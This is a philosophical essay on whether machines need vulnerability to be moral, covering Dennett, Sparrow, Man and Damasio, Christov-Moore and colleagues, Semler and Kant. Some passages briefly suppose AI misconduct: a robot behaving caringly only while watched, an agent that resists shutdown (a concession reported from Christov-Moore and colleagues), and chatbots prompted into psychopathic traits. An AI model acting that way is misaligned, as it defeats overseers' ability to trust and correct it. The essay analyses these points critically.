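The game also leaves out honesty, a motive that matters a great deal in ethics. Its roofer mends the roof only because cheating would cost him too much, so we wouldn't call him honest, though we might hire him. An honest roofer would finish the job even if the householder died the day after paying him and nobody else knew about the deposit. We could represent him by adding a personal cost of £4,000 for breaking his word, and he would then keep it without any outside penalty.

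DeBardeleben points out that societies do not rely on good character alone, but also have institutions that can investigate people and limit their authority. This is reasonable, because strangers cannot see one another's consciences. But liability to punishment is then a safeguard for cases in which character fails or nobody can check it, so it does not follow that designers of ethical machines should try to copy the fear of punishment.

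### Tools instead of artificial persons

By 2019 Dennett thought that strong AI was possible in principle but undesirable, and he does not conclude that engineers should make robots vulnerable so that they can sign contracts. He says that there are enough conscious agents already and that we need intelligent tools, which have no rights and no feelings to hurt. He had once been more open to machine responsibility. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a draft essay on the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett (1996) judged the chess computer Deep Blue a responsible opponent for Garry Kasparov but not a fully responsible moral agent. He suggested that with wider horizons it might move into the "arenas of injury and benefit" where people operate.

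Dennett would hold the people who operate AI tools responsible by licensing them, much as we license pharmacists and crane operators, and requiring them to post a bond that they forfeit if things go wrong. In the roofing game, the robot still has nothing to lose, but an operator who has put up £10,000 has a good reason to supply a robot that mends roofs. Dennett also imagines an inverted Turing test, in which the human judge must be able to spot a system's weaknesses before getting a licence.

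He wants people to condemn humanlike touches in these products as false advertising. An example in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) supports his case. Designers can win more empathy and care from users by giving an AI apparent vulnerabilities, such as a need to "rest". Pretending to be tired doesn't give a robot anything more to lose.

This is a sensible policy for a world in which people readily mistake programs for persons. But Dennett's comparison with children limits what his argument can show about ethics, because a child who is too young to make a binding contract can still have a good deal of moral competence. A girl of seven can promise to feed the neighbours' cat and then feed it every day because she knows it will be hungry.

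### Whether punishment can reach a machine

Robert Sparrow's argument requires a machine to have more than something to lose before it can be held to account. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, such as deliberately bombing soldiers who had clearly surrendered. He argues that it would be unfair to blame programmers who took care and warned of the system's limits, since a machine that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target either, so the machine is the only remaining candidate for blame.

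Sparrow holds that anyone who is morally responsible must be an appropriate object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. He argues that docking a machine's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered as a result, in a way that moves us. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the machine was "suffering" because it had friction in its gears or couldn't go online to play chess. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent.

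A machine that met this condition would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk. Sparrow concludes that nobody could properly be held responsible for what fully autonomous weapons did, and that it is therefore wrong to use them.

Sparrow's condition is stricter than Dennett's. A robot that valued its wages could have a reason to keep its promises, which is all that Dennett's condition requires, but Sparrow would still say that docking its wages was not punishment if the robot did not suffer. His argument therefore depends on the claim that punishment must involve suffering, which he largely assumes.

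Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, questions this assumption. He imagines a military robot with "machine guilt", a painless state that registers how wrong an action was and changes how the robot judges similar actions in future. Cogley admits that what we did to such a robot might not strictly be punishment, so he calls it "punishment*". But it could express condemnation, correct the robot and help to restore trust, which are among the usual reasons for punishing people. He thinks it counts in the robots' favour if they can improve without feeling bad and human offenders can't.

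This is a good reply if the purpose of punishment is correction or deterrence. It will not satisfy someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer, although Cogley hopes such people will reconsider. The reply also risks counting any software update as punishment. Cogley tries to avoid this by requiring the robot to respond to moral criticism and acknowledge its fault to other people, which would take more than installing a patch.

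Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products. If engineers properly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous weapons that put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Cogley objects that we would not excuse a soldier's war crime just because her battalion was better trained than the last one. His objection depends on treating the robot as a soldier who can choose to do wrong, whereas on Dennett's view the robot is more like the bridge.

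People may start blaming robots before philosophers agree on whether they should. In an experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had found too few objects to win a game. Afterwards, 65% of them held it at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. Experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so these people were blaming a robot that had not chosen what it said.

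### Remorse and the app

Sparrow later turned from punishment to remorse in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), which describes a hypothetical man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If treatment stops, the father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

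Sparrow believes Adam has hardly thought at all. We would not criticise someone for letting an app calculate the cost of a mortgage, because it makes no difference who does the sum. But a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, and if Adam later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision. Sparrow argues that the best moral advice comes from people whose lives give weight to their words, and a machine has no such life. It also cannot make a moral decision of its own, because we cannot make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. He describes this as another way of saying that machines cannot be responsible.

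This argument concerns vulnerability to guilt, which does not depend on physical fragility. An immortal being could be very vulnerable to guilt, even if a fragile robot with a failing battery felt none. Making machines easier to damage would therefore not answer Sparrow, who struggles to imagine any machine feeling remorse.

The example is persuasive about Adam but is weaker evidence about the app. Adam would be just as shallow if he sent the question to a wise priest and obeyed the reply without reading past the first line, even though the priest's advice could be right.

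Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story to bring out the opposite intuition. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonises over his father, cannot decide, and is running out of time. He considers flipping a coin, then realises that Hal knows him better than anyone else and asks for its advice, based on his own values and his father's. He accepts that the decision will still be his. Gogoshin expects readers not to criticise this Adam, and most probably won't.

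The changes make Adam more thoughtful and Hal better informed, so it is hard to tell which change removes the criticism. Hal is also mainly good at predicting Adam. If Adam were a selfish son who wanted his inheritance, an accurate Hal might help him act on that wish. Gogoshin recognises that Hal need not have values of its own, and that giving sound advice is not the same as being ethical.

Gogoshin's other points bear more directly on accountability. Gogoshin argues that most moral failures come from weakness, selfishness or inattention rather than from not knowing what is right, and that a machine might be better than a person at following its own advice. Remorse helps people reform, and we tend to trust those who can feel it, but that is a fact about how human morality works. Something else might make a machine notice what matters and act on it. Gogoshin does not describe a mechanism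 for this, so the question remains open, and Gogoshin aims to show only that.

### Who should bear the weight of a decision

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) focuses on the person affected by a decision, such as a defendant sentenced to life in prison or a patient who learns that nobody will pay for a life-saving treatment. She argues that such people are owed a decision by someone who understands what it means for their particular lives and takes responsibility for it. In her view, this holds even if a machine would have reached the same decision as a human expert.

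Susienka bases this on *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as moral agents. A judge who shows it sees the defendant as an equal in a vulnerable position, endorses the sentence as her own, and feels how serious it is. Susienka thinks AI cannot show this respect, partly because it does not take part in the "shared vulnerability that can give rise to compassion". Having an official approve the machine's output may not be enough, because people under pressure to be efficient will rarely overrule it.

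Part of this is convincing. Most of us would want a doctor to tell us that our treatment was stopping, and would feel insulted by a printout, even an accurate one. But it is not clear how much the argument depends on vulnerability. Susienka also relies on the duties that doctors and judges already have towards particular people, and says that even if an AI could bear the weight of such decisions, we might be wrong to hand them to an agent without those ties. A human judge can also fail to bear that weight. A distracted judge who rushes through forty cases in a morning is as mortal as the defendant but gives him very little recognition.

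Her complaint that AI judges people by statistics is weaker. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a good doctor also relies on how similar patients have fared, and ignoring them would not show the patient more respect. Susienka is more careful about exceptions. She accepts that a defendant from a group the courts have long mistreated might prefer an AI judge, and that delegating may sometimes be the best option available. She wants the public to decide where a right to a human decision should apply.

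In the care home, this right might cover a decision to stop treating the old man, but it would be odd to extend it to whether the robot should call a nurse when it finds him on the floor, since he would hardly want to wait for a person to decide. Even where the right applies, it gives no reason to doubt the machine's judgement, because Susienka assumes from the start that the machine gets the answer right.

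## The proposal to build machines that can be harmed

Dennett thinks robots are too invulnerable to make promises, and he would keep them as tools. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio also think that today's robots have nothing at stake, but they want engineers to change this. Their 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, starts from the common view of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't specify whose goals they are. A robot's goals are usually its designer's, while an organism has its own goal of staying alive. Man and Damasio propose machines with the same overriding goal, and think that such machines might come to "care about what they do or think".

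### A skin that can tear

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a self-regulating machine called the "homeostat". According to *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*, it adjusted its own settings after an outside disturbance to stay stable. Man and Damasio think soft robotics and deep learning now allow something more ambitious.

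A metal robot doesn't need to detect a paper cut. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the alternative Man and Damasio have in mind, a robot with soft skin full of electronic sensors. If something cuts the skin and threatens the parts underneath, the robot detects the damage and starts a repair. A neural network combines readings from inside the robot with input from its cameras and microphones, so the robot can learn which things around it tend to harm it. In the care home, it might learn that the latch on the linen cupboard tears its sleeve, and take the trolley round the other way. Man and Damasio hope the robot would find such solutions itself, without a programmer having to foresee each danger.

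They also think that a robot doesn't need feelings as long as people keep it charged, connected and at a comfortable temperature. Staff at the care home who want a reliable robot will mend it promptly, but the better they maintain it, the less it needs feelings. To follow the proposal, they would have to leave some of the upkeep to the robot and accept that it will sometimes fail.

Man and Damasio claim that these machines would have "equivalents to feeling". Damasio went a little further in an interview for the Science News article *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, saying that robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" to be conscious. *Who Needs Needy Machine Consciousness?* (2023) takes the possibility seriously and concludes that we should avoid building such machines.

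When Man and Damasio summarise their proposal, they promise equivalents to feeling, better performance in varied environments, and a platform for studying consciousness. They do not list ethical behaviour among these benefits, but they discuss it when they consider stories in which robots turn on their makers. They suggest that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous if it also had empathy, and they offer two rules for it, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They contend that if a robot already had genuine feelings, "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" would make it behave ethically.

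A robot's reason to help others comes from the link between their distress and its own internal state. Suppose the home has two soft-skinned robots that protect themselves equally well, but only one has an internal state that gets worse when it detects that somebody nearby is in distress. Only that robot has a reason of its own to stop for the man on the floor. The skin still matters, because another person's pain can't lower the well-being of a machine that has none, but designers have to build the link as well. The link also fits awkwardly with Man and Damasio's hope that robots would discover their basic values for themselves, since a robot free to work out how best to stay intact might conclude that it would do better without the link.

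The roboticist Minoru Asada had made a related proposal earlier in 2019, in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*. His robot would first have a nervous system for pain and learn from its own injuries. Later it would share the pain of others through a mechanism modelled on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Asada hoped that empathy and then morality would develop as a result. He at least proposed how a capacity for pain could lead to morality, though he called the whole idea a working hypothesis.

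### What the patent covers

Damasio and Man also patented the idea, or at least part of it, in *Machines with feeling analogues* (2024), US patent 12,118,449, which belongs to the University of Southern California.

The published application, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), describes a machine with a soft or stretchable housing, motors, and sensors that monitor both the housing and its surroundings. A neural network uses the sensor data to calculate a "homeostasis level", which reflects the condition of the housing and how the surroundings and the machine's tasks are likely to affect it. The machine starts, stops or changes a task based on this level. If its housing is intact, a robot may continue on its route, because a bump would not do much damage. If the housing is already torn, the robot changes its route to avoid another bump, and it may use its motors to repair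 the tear.

The application also describes a simulated organism, evidently related to the digit-reading network of Man and colleagues. The organism gains energy from accepting a handwritten zero or one, but a zero inhibits its nervous system and a one excites it.

None of the twenty claims in the application mentions empathy, or the condition of anyone except the machine. An article from Damasio's university, Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, makes the idea sound much closer to ethics. Crable writes that programmers could have an AI treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good actions would steady it. Crable adds that Damasio has a patent for his idea. The application explains how bumping into a table could upset this balance in a robot, but not how telling a lie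 could.

A care robot that rolls past a patient lying on the floor suffers no physical damage. For neglect to harm the robot's "health", a programmer has to classify it as an undesired action and make a health variable fall whenever it happens. That variable is then only a stored number. If a low value slowed the robot's processor, the variable would affect how well the robot works, but the judgment that neglect is wrong would still come from the programmer rather than from the robot's own vulnerability.

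### The comparison with a sociopath

Man and Damasio make a bolder claim in a short *Science Robotics* article with Christov-Moore, Reggente and other colleagues (2023). They object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, and has overlooked affect. They think this neglect promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

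According to Crable, human sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain. They can learn intellectually how to react to it, but this hardly stops them from doing harm. An AI that predicts emotions and produces sympathetic replies is supposedly in the same position, and may even be worse off, because a sociopath at least fears what could happen to himself. Damasio concludes that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

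But the sociopath is an odd example to support the claim that acting ethically requires vulnerability, since sociopaths can be hurt too, as Véliz acknowledges about psychopaths. They lack a link between harm to other people and harm to themselves, and making them more vulnerable would not create one.

A sociopath can read people, and he also has wants of his own, which are a large part of what makes him dangerous. A program that recognises pain in faces and calls a nurse can read people too, but it wants nothing from them. If its designers gave it a well-being to protect, and the link between that well-being and other people's failed, it would become more like a sociopath.

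Crable's evidence that AI already behaves like a sociopath comes mainly from Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology. She describes a model that produced racist remarks and talk of killing humans after someone told it that the capital of Germany was Paris. The model was equally invulnerable before and after this, so its invulnerability cannot explain the change, though it might help to explain why nothing held the model back.

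Lulla also finds that a little prompting gets chatbots to adopt the traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but strongly kind prompts leave them "kind of neutral". She has been studying publicly released models, so her work does not test whether a vulnerable model would resist the first kind of prompt.

In the 2023 article, the claim that vulnerability is necessary needs the most support. To establish that claim, Christov-Moore and colleagues would have to rule out every other way of getting a machine to avoid harming people, including duty scores like those in the Andersons' eldercare robot. The example of human sociopaths does not rule these out, because sociopaths are only one kind of mind without affective empathy, and they were not designed to look after anyone.

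### Sensitivity, health and death as engineering terms

A later paper, with Damasio again among the authors, tries to show how concern for others could grow out of vulnerability without a designer having to add it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, take two ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, being-in-the-world and being-towards-death, and restate them in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Their agent consists of sensors, actuators (such as motors) and a *policy*, which selects an action on the basis of what the sensors report. The main definitions are easier to follow with the care robot in mind:

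- *Sensitivity* is the ability of states of the world to alter the agent's own sensors, policy or actuators. If the robot's camera blurs when the battery runs down, the robot is sensitive to its charge.
- A *terminal state* is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does.
- *Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its parts. A robot with ten minutes of charge left, fifteen minutes from the only charger, has already lost its integrity although it is still moving.
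- *Health* is the likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some period.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which changes in the agent's parts make a terminal state more likely.
- A *mortal* agent is one that has to contend with terminal states from which no outside reset will rescue it.

Simulated agents often "die", but they are not mortal in this sense because the experimenter restarts the program and they try again. Dennett's robot with a backup copy is harder to classify. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that a state can be terminal from the agent's own point of view even if someone else could restore parts of it, which suggests that the robot is mortal. But they also say that an outside reset must not be able to undo a terminal state, and restoring a backup looks very much like an outside reset.

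They give many ways to build sensitivity into a simulation. Programmers could make motors weaken with use, tie the sharpness of the sensors to an energy store, or let "stress" disturb the policy. They accept that this exposes the agent to harm, but argue that it also lets the agent change dramatically when its surroundings do. They compare this to the way people adapt to great upheavals over a lifetime, because experience changes more in them than a few stored values. This is a reason to expect vulnerable agents to be adaptable, which might make a robot more useful in a care home but would not necessarily make it kinder.

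None of the definitions mentions feeling. The paper includes a theory that good and bad feelings are based on predicted changes in integrity, but a robot could fit every definition even if that theory were false.

### Keeping options open

A mortal agent in a complicated world can't list every danger in advance. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that it should instead try to maximise its *empowerment*, which is roughly its capacity to influence what happens next. One of them, the computer scientist Daniel Polani, helped to introduce a measure of this in 2005. In words, it is

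*uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known,*

when the agent chooses among its actions in whatever way makes this difference largest. The unit is the bit, and *n* equally likely outcomes amount to log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty.

Suppose the robot can reliably drive to any of eight rooms. Knowing which command it will follow reduces an observer's uncertainty about its destination from eight possibilities, or 3 bits, to none, so the robot's empowerment is 3 bits. If a damaged wheel leaves it able to reach only two rooms, its empowerment drops to 1 bit. If it breaks down completely, every command leaves it where it is, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Its empowerment is also 0 bits if its steering fails and every command sends it to a random room. It could still end up in any of the eight, but it has no control over which, so knowing the command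 would not help anyone predict its destination.

Every terminal state therefore has zero empowerment, and an agent that keeps its empowerment high will tend to avoid them. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect more empowerment to mean more integrity. This is less certain between the extremes. A robot at the top of the main staircase can reach more rooms than one parked in its charging dock, but it is in much more danger. Looking further ahead helps, because a fall would remove all later options, and Christov-Moore and colleagues stress that an agent must look far ahead.

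### From the robot's options to other people's

So far the agent cares about nobody else. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that other agents can increase or reduce its options, deliberately or just by getting in the way, so it needs a good model of them. They also argue that agents who share resources and information can reach futures that none of them could reach alone. Disabling a rival may bring a quick gain, but it also removes a possible partner, and they think that loss often outweighs the gain in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone. Protecting another agent's ability to act therefore becomes "instrumentally valuable". If a nurse frees the robot whenever its wheel jams, the robot has a reason to move a cable that she might trip over.

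The last part of the route concerns the boundary between the agent and the world. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this boundary is not fixed, because an embodied agent has imperfect control even over its own body. The agent can treat anything that coordinates reliably with its own future as part of itself, and this may include another agent. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

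The early part of the route through empowerment is quite different from the check. A robot running the check predicts what an injury would do to it if it were in the nurse's place. On this route, it predicts how her injury would affect its own future, without imagining itself in her place. It could do this without any model of what a broken hip is to a nurse, as long as it could predict that she would stop coming to work. Damasio's remark about treating harm to others as harm to oneself fits the check much better, and only the "slippery slope" part of the route comes close to it.

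### A patient who can do nothing in return

Suppose the old man is now dying, will not live past tomorrow night, and would like company. The robot could sit with him until morning, which would run down its battery, or it could return to its dock. He will never free its wheel, recommend it to anyone or share a future with it, so his usefulness to the robot gives it no reason to stay.

One defence of building machines that can be harmed is that other people can reward or punish them. For example, staff might stop maintaining a robot that abandoned dying patients. This could well keep the robot at the bedside while a nurse was watching, but it gives the robot as much reason to appear caring as to be caring, so the robot might still abandon a patient at night if nobody was there to see.

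Another reason the robot might help a dying patient is that it can never be quite sure he will die. This is a sensible reason to help patients generally, because predictions about illness are often wrong. But Christov-Moore and colleagues expect their agents to develop rich causal models of the world and the people in it. As those models improve, the robot will get better at predicting who will recover, and uncertainty will give it less reason to help those who are dying.

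The expanding self looks more promising. If the man and the robot have lived alongside each other for a year, he may have become part of what the robot protects as itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow that other agents' welfare might become part of an agent's own viability in this way, and not just useful to it. However, others become part of the agent's self by coordinating with it, being reliable and sharing a future with it. A dying man sleeps at odd hours, stops answering, and has almost no future left, so by these tests he would drop out of the robot's self just as his need became greatest. A patient who arrived that afternoon would never have been part of it. In Nussbaum's account, by contrast, concern for someone comes first and makes his losses one's own.

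Their argument about irreversible actions doesn't help him much either. They expect an agent that has learned how much it can lose from such actions to become cautious about drastic steps, and they think this could be a useful safeguard in powerful AI. But the agent is protecting its own range of possible futures, and the death of one old man, though irreversible, hardly narrows that range.

Empowerment can also be the wrong thing for the robot to protect. Morphine may relieve the man's pain but leave him too drowsy to do much, and he may want it anyway. A robot that measured his good by his empowerment would count the drowsiness as a loss and ignore the relief. Having options is a fair proxy for what helps someone with years to live, but comfort usually matters more to someone with a day left.

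Another mechanism from Christov-Moore and colleagues, which they call stress-sharing, does better. If the man's distress raises the robot's own drive, the robot has a reason to ease it whether or not he can repay the favour. This passes the test at least when he is visibly suffering, but if he is lying quietly and would like somebody there, the robot may detect nothing to relieve. One could still call the care instrumental, because the robot eases his distress to restore its own balance. It could do that just as well by going where it can no longer hear him, unless its designers prevent this.

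But the evidence Christov-Moore and colleagues cite suggests that vulnerability alone does not create such a link. In simulations by Yoshida and Man, agents that had to look after their own survival showed care only when their drives included a partner's condition. In another cited experiment, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it did this when its representation included the pet's states. In both cases, somebody had arranged for the other's condition to count. Christov-Moore and colleagues want others to matter to a machine because of the conditions it lives under, without anyone imposing this as a value from outside. A link that a programmer writes in does not seem to meet that standard.

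Perhaps the best defence of the proposal, which Christov-Moore and colleagues do not quite make, is that a disposition can begin because it is useful and later stop depending on its usefulness. Human compassion probably evolved because it helped our ancestors and their relatives to survive, yet people sit up with dying strangers. A robot might similarly learn to look after patients because doing so usually benefits it, and go on looking after those who can do nothing for it in return. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want their agents to keep learning throughout their lives, so a robot could also learn to stop looking after those patients. Only an experiment could show whether it would, and they propose several lines of future work on cooperation but report no experiment of their own. They also concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down.

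### Growing up with limits

In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026), Pietro Morasso of the Italian Institute of Technology says that human intelligence develops through a body, social contact and particular experiences, including an awareness of our limitations and of life and death. He calls this the "fundamental reason" for our natural ethical sensitivity. He considers foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind today's chatbots, disembodied and "ethically-agnostic" however much information they absorb. He thinks giving one a robot's body would not solve the problem, because its reasoning part would still have developed separately from its movements and senses.

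Morasso separates intelligence, which concerns what is true, from ethics and wisdom, which concern what is right and what is good. He cites psychological research in which intelligence and wisdom do not consistently rise together, which supports his warning that more knowledge alone will not make a machine a wise decision-maker. He also raises a reasonable practical objection to the two obvious remedies, selecting ethical training data or attaching a set of values to the finished model. Organisations have published several lists of principles without agreeing on a common framework, and neither remedy guarantees that the system will behave reliably on its own. He therefore wants people to be able to override any decision they delegate.

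The claim about limits and death is mostly assertion. Morasso mentions the inscription "Know yourself" at Delphi, which he reads as an instruction to recognise our finiteness, and later includes life and death among the experiences that shape us. He does not explain how knowing that one will die leads to concern for anyone else. It can, but it can also make people grab what they can while there is time. For the larger claim that full embodiment is indispensable to ethics, he cites a preprint and an earlier paper he co-wrote. His examples of machines going wrong come largely from Isaac Asimov's stories and Stanley Kubrick's films, which illustrate the worry well but are not evidence for it.

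Even if every ethical being we know of grew up in a mortal body, there could be other ways to become ethical. Having a mortal body also cannot explain why some people are decent and others cruel, since everyone has one. Morasso partly recognises this when he says that people acquire wisdom only with careful education and suitable institutions. But then education may explain much of what he credits to the body. He rejects training and added values for machines because they offer no guarantee, but bringing up a child offers no guarantee either.

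In discussing what engineers should build, Morasso describes neuromorphic chips, which imitate how neurons compute and can use much less energy than ordinary processors. He hopes they will eventually run "baby robots" that start with a minimal set of abilities and learn in close contact with human companions. He admits that nobody yet has a solid general theory for designing the algorithms. Low energy use is a good engineering aim, but he gives no reason to think it makes a robot more considerate. His plan also doesn't make robots mortal or give them a way to become aware of their limits, so they could lack the awareness of life and death that he counts among the sources of human ethics.

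## The argument that moral competence needs no vulnerability

Man, Damasio and Morasso look for the source of ethics in a body that can be damaged. Many philosophers have looked for it in reason, or simply in what an agent does. On either view, the condition of the care robot's battery and casing is irrelevant to whether it acts ethically. The robot needs to notice that the man on the floor is in trouble, count this as a reason to stop, and stop.

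### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), set aside whether a machine has feelings, mental states or free will, and call the result "mind-less morality". On their account, a system is an agent if it has three properties. *Interactivity* means it changes its state in response to a stimulus, as the care robot does when it hears a call and stops. *Autonomy* means it can also change its state without a stimulus, for example by starting its evening round unprompted. *Adaptability* means it can change the rules by which it changes state, as a robot would if it learned that most falls happen after supper and began to visit the frailest residents then.

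Whether a system has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer uses to describe it. A visitor who watches the robot in the corridor sees its habits change from month to month. An engineer who reads its code may see a single learning procedure that never changes, so at her level the robot isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

Morality then becomes a threshold on whatever the observer measures. Suppose she measures how long the robot takes to call a nurse after detecting a fall, and sets the threshold at two minutes. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any violates it. One slow call would therefore make the robot evil, which seems odd if the cause was a dusty microphone. But Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so calling the robot evil in their sense does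 not blame it.

This account does not require the robot to be vulnerable to harm. However, most of the moral judgement lies in choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold, and in the care home a person does both. A robot that reported every fall within two minutes would pass even if it ignored a woman crying in her room, because nobody had thought to measure that. Moral competence includes recognising what matters, and meeting the threshold does not show that the robot can do this. *Levels of abstraction and morality* also finds difficulties in how Floridi and Sanders use their three criteria. Their account may well be a useful way to describe software, but anyone who agrees with Véliz that moral agents act for reasons will say that it does not describe moral agency.

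### Semler's unconscious robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, regards accounts like this one as highly revisionary and keeps to a stricter standard. She holds that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She imagines philosophers helping computer scientists to build such an agent, but without being able to make it conscious. There would be nothing it was like to be this robot, but its memory and reasoning could use what its sensors detected. She argues that the robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires.

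Semler begins with *action*. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and she argues that these states need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and takes her passport to Zurich, without experiencing that belief. Desire is a harder case because wanting something often has a feeling. But Thea can want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and this state is a desire because of its role, along with her beliefs, in getting her to act. An unconscious robot could have a state that plays the same role.

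The robot must also have *moral concepts*, which for Semler means being able to apply concepts such as wrongness and pain accurately and in sophisticated ways. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Similarly, the robot could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, without knowing what pain feels like. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, comparing an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by their frequency, who would miss the connections between colours and moods. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because of its association with fire and blood.

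The next capacity is *responsiveness to moral reasons*. Aleks can go home by a short path, where he will injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where nobody gets hurt. To respond to the moral reasons, he must notice the injury, count it against the short path, and be able to decide differently if the reasons change. People often notice pain because it upsets them, but they can also learn about it from a description or by being told. Semler says an agent must acquire this information, but how it does so doesn't matter.

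For *moral understanding*, Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, none of which obviously requires a feeling. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong and, given that it is wrong, identify the reasons. She can also do both in a similar but different case. A robot that understood why it should not leave the man on the floor could therefore work out why it should not leave a woman stuck in the bath.

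People who object that such a robot would still not *really* understand usually assume that we grasp others' suffering by extending our own. Semler doubts that our understanding depends much on this. Mel has been sad, but a depressed friend could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. We also have no idea what it is like to be an octopus, yet we understand that it may be wrong to hurt one.

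Semler's octopus example may support her argument less than she thinks, because we already know what suffering is and need only learn from biologists that octopuses suffer too. Semler recognises this problem. The people in her examples are all conscious, and she concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She mainly wants to shift the burden of proof to her opponents, who would then have to explain why a small amount of felt experience turns moral knowledge into understanding.

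She also uses the example of a philosophical zombie, which has no feelings but by definition applies moral concepts exactly as people do. If zombies are conceivable, there is no contradiction in something using these concepts correctly without feeling. But engineers would still not know how to get a machine to do so, and in practice the only workable way may require feeling.

Finally, good feelings and guilt help *motivate* people to act well, but most philosophers reject the idea that everyone acts only for their own pleasure. Semler therefore thinks that something other than feeling could motivate good action, and that a robot could simply desire that other people be well off. She adds that an unconscious agent might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish ones. Man and Damasio, by contrast, expect a machine to care about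 others only after it has something of its own to care about.

Semler is arguing about consciousness, but none of the capacities she lists seems to need a working condition that can decline, either. If her list is complete, her argument also applies to the engineer's kind of vulnerability.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems do not qualify as moral agents. She holds that they have no mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and that they have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. She also thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because what should have been a moral action then becomes mere behaviour.

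### A will with no needs

Immanuel Kant went further than Semler and made a being without needs his model of perfect goodness. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a holy will, such as God's, which always wills what reason requires. It has no contrary inclinations, so "ought" does not apply to it. Duties are for beings like us, who often want to do something else. Kant thought our inclinations indicate needs, so on his view our needs explain why we find morality difficult, not why we are capable of it.

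Kant describes a man who used to enjoy helping people but whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others. He can still help them, and despite his indifference he does so because it is his duty. Kant thinks that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Many readers have found this chilly, and would prefer a friend who visited them in hospital because he liked them. But they would probably agree that the grieving man knows what he ought to do.

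Kant's best-known argument for helping others works less well for an invulnerable agent. He imagines a prosperous man who harms nobody but sees no reason to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everybody lived like this, but argues that the man cannot consistently will it, because he may one day need the love and sympathy that his own rule would deny him. This is quite close to the check, since the man has to imagine himself in trouble. A robot that could never need help could will universal indifference without conflict, so the argument would give it no reason to stop for the man on the floor.

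Kant has another argument that avoids this difficulty. He holds that we must treat people as ends in themselves, which includes furthering their aims as far as we can. This duty doesn't depend on the helper having needs. A Kantian can therefore explain why an agent without needs should be kind, but only by appealing to the value of persons.

A robot needs more than freedom from temptation to have a holy will, since even a brick has that. It would also have to recognise reasons and act on them. Jeanette Kennett argues in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that this concern for reasons is what makes someone a moral agent. In her view, many autistic people have it although they find other people's feelings hard to read, while psychopaths lack it. If a robot with something like this concern were unsure whether the old man on the floor needed help, it might ask him. If he explained that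 he was doing his back exercises, it would leave him alone.

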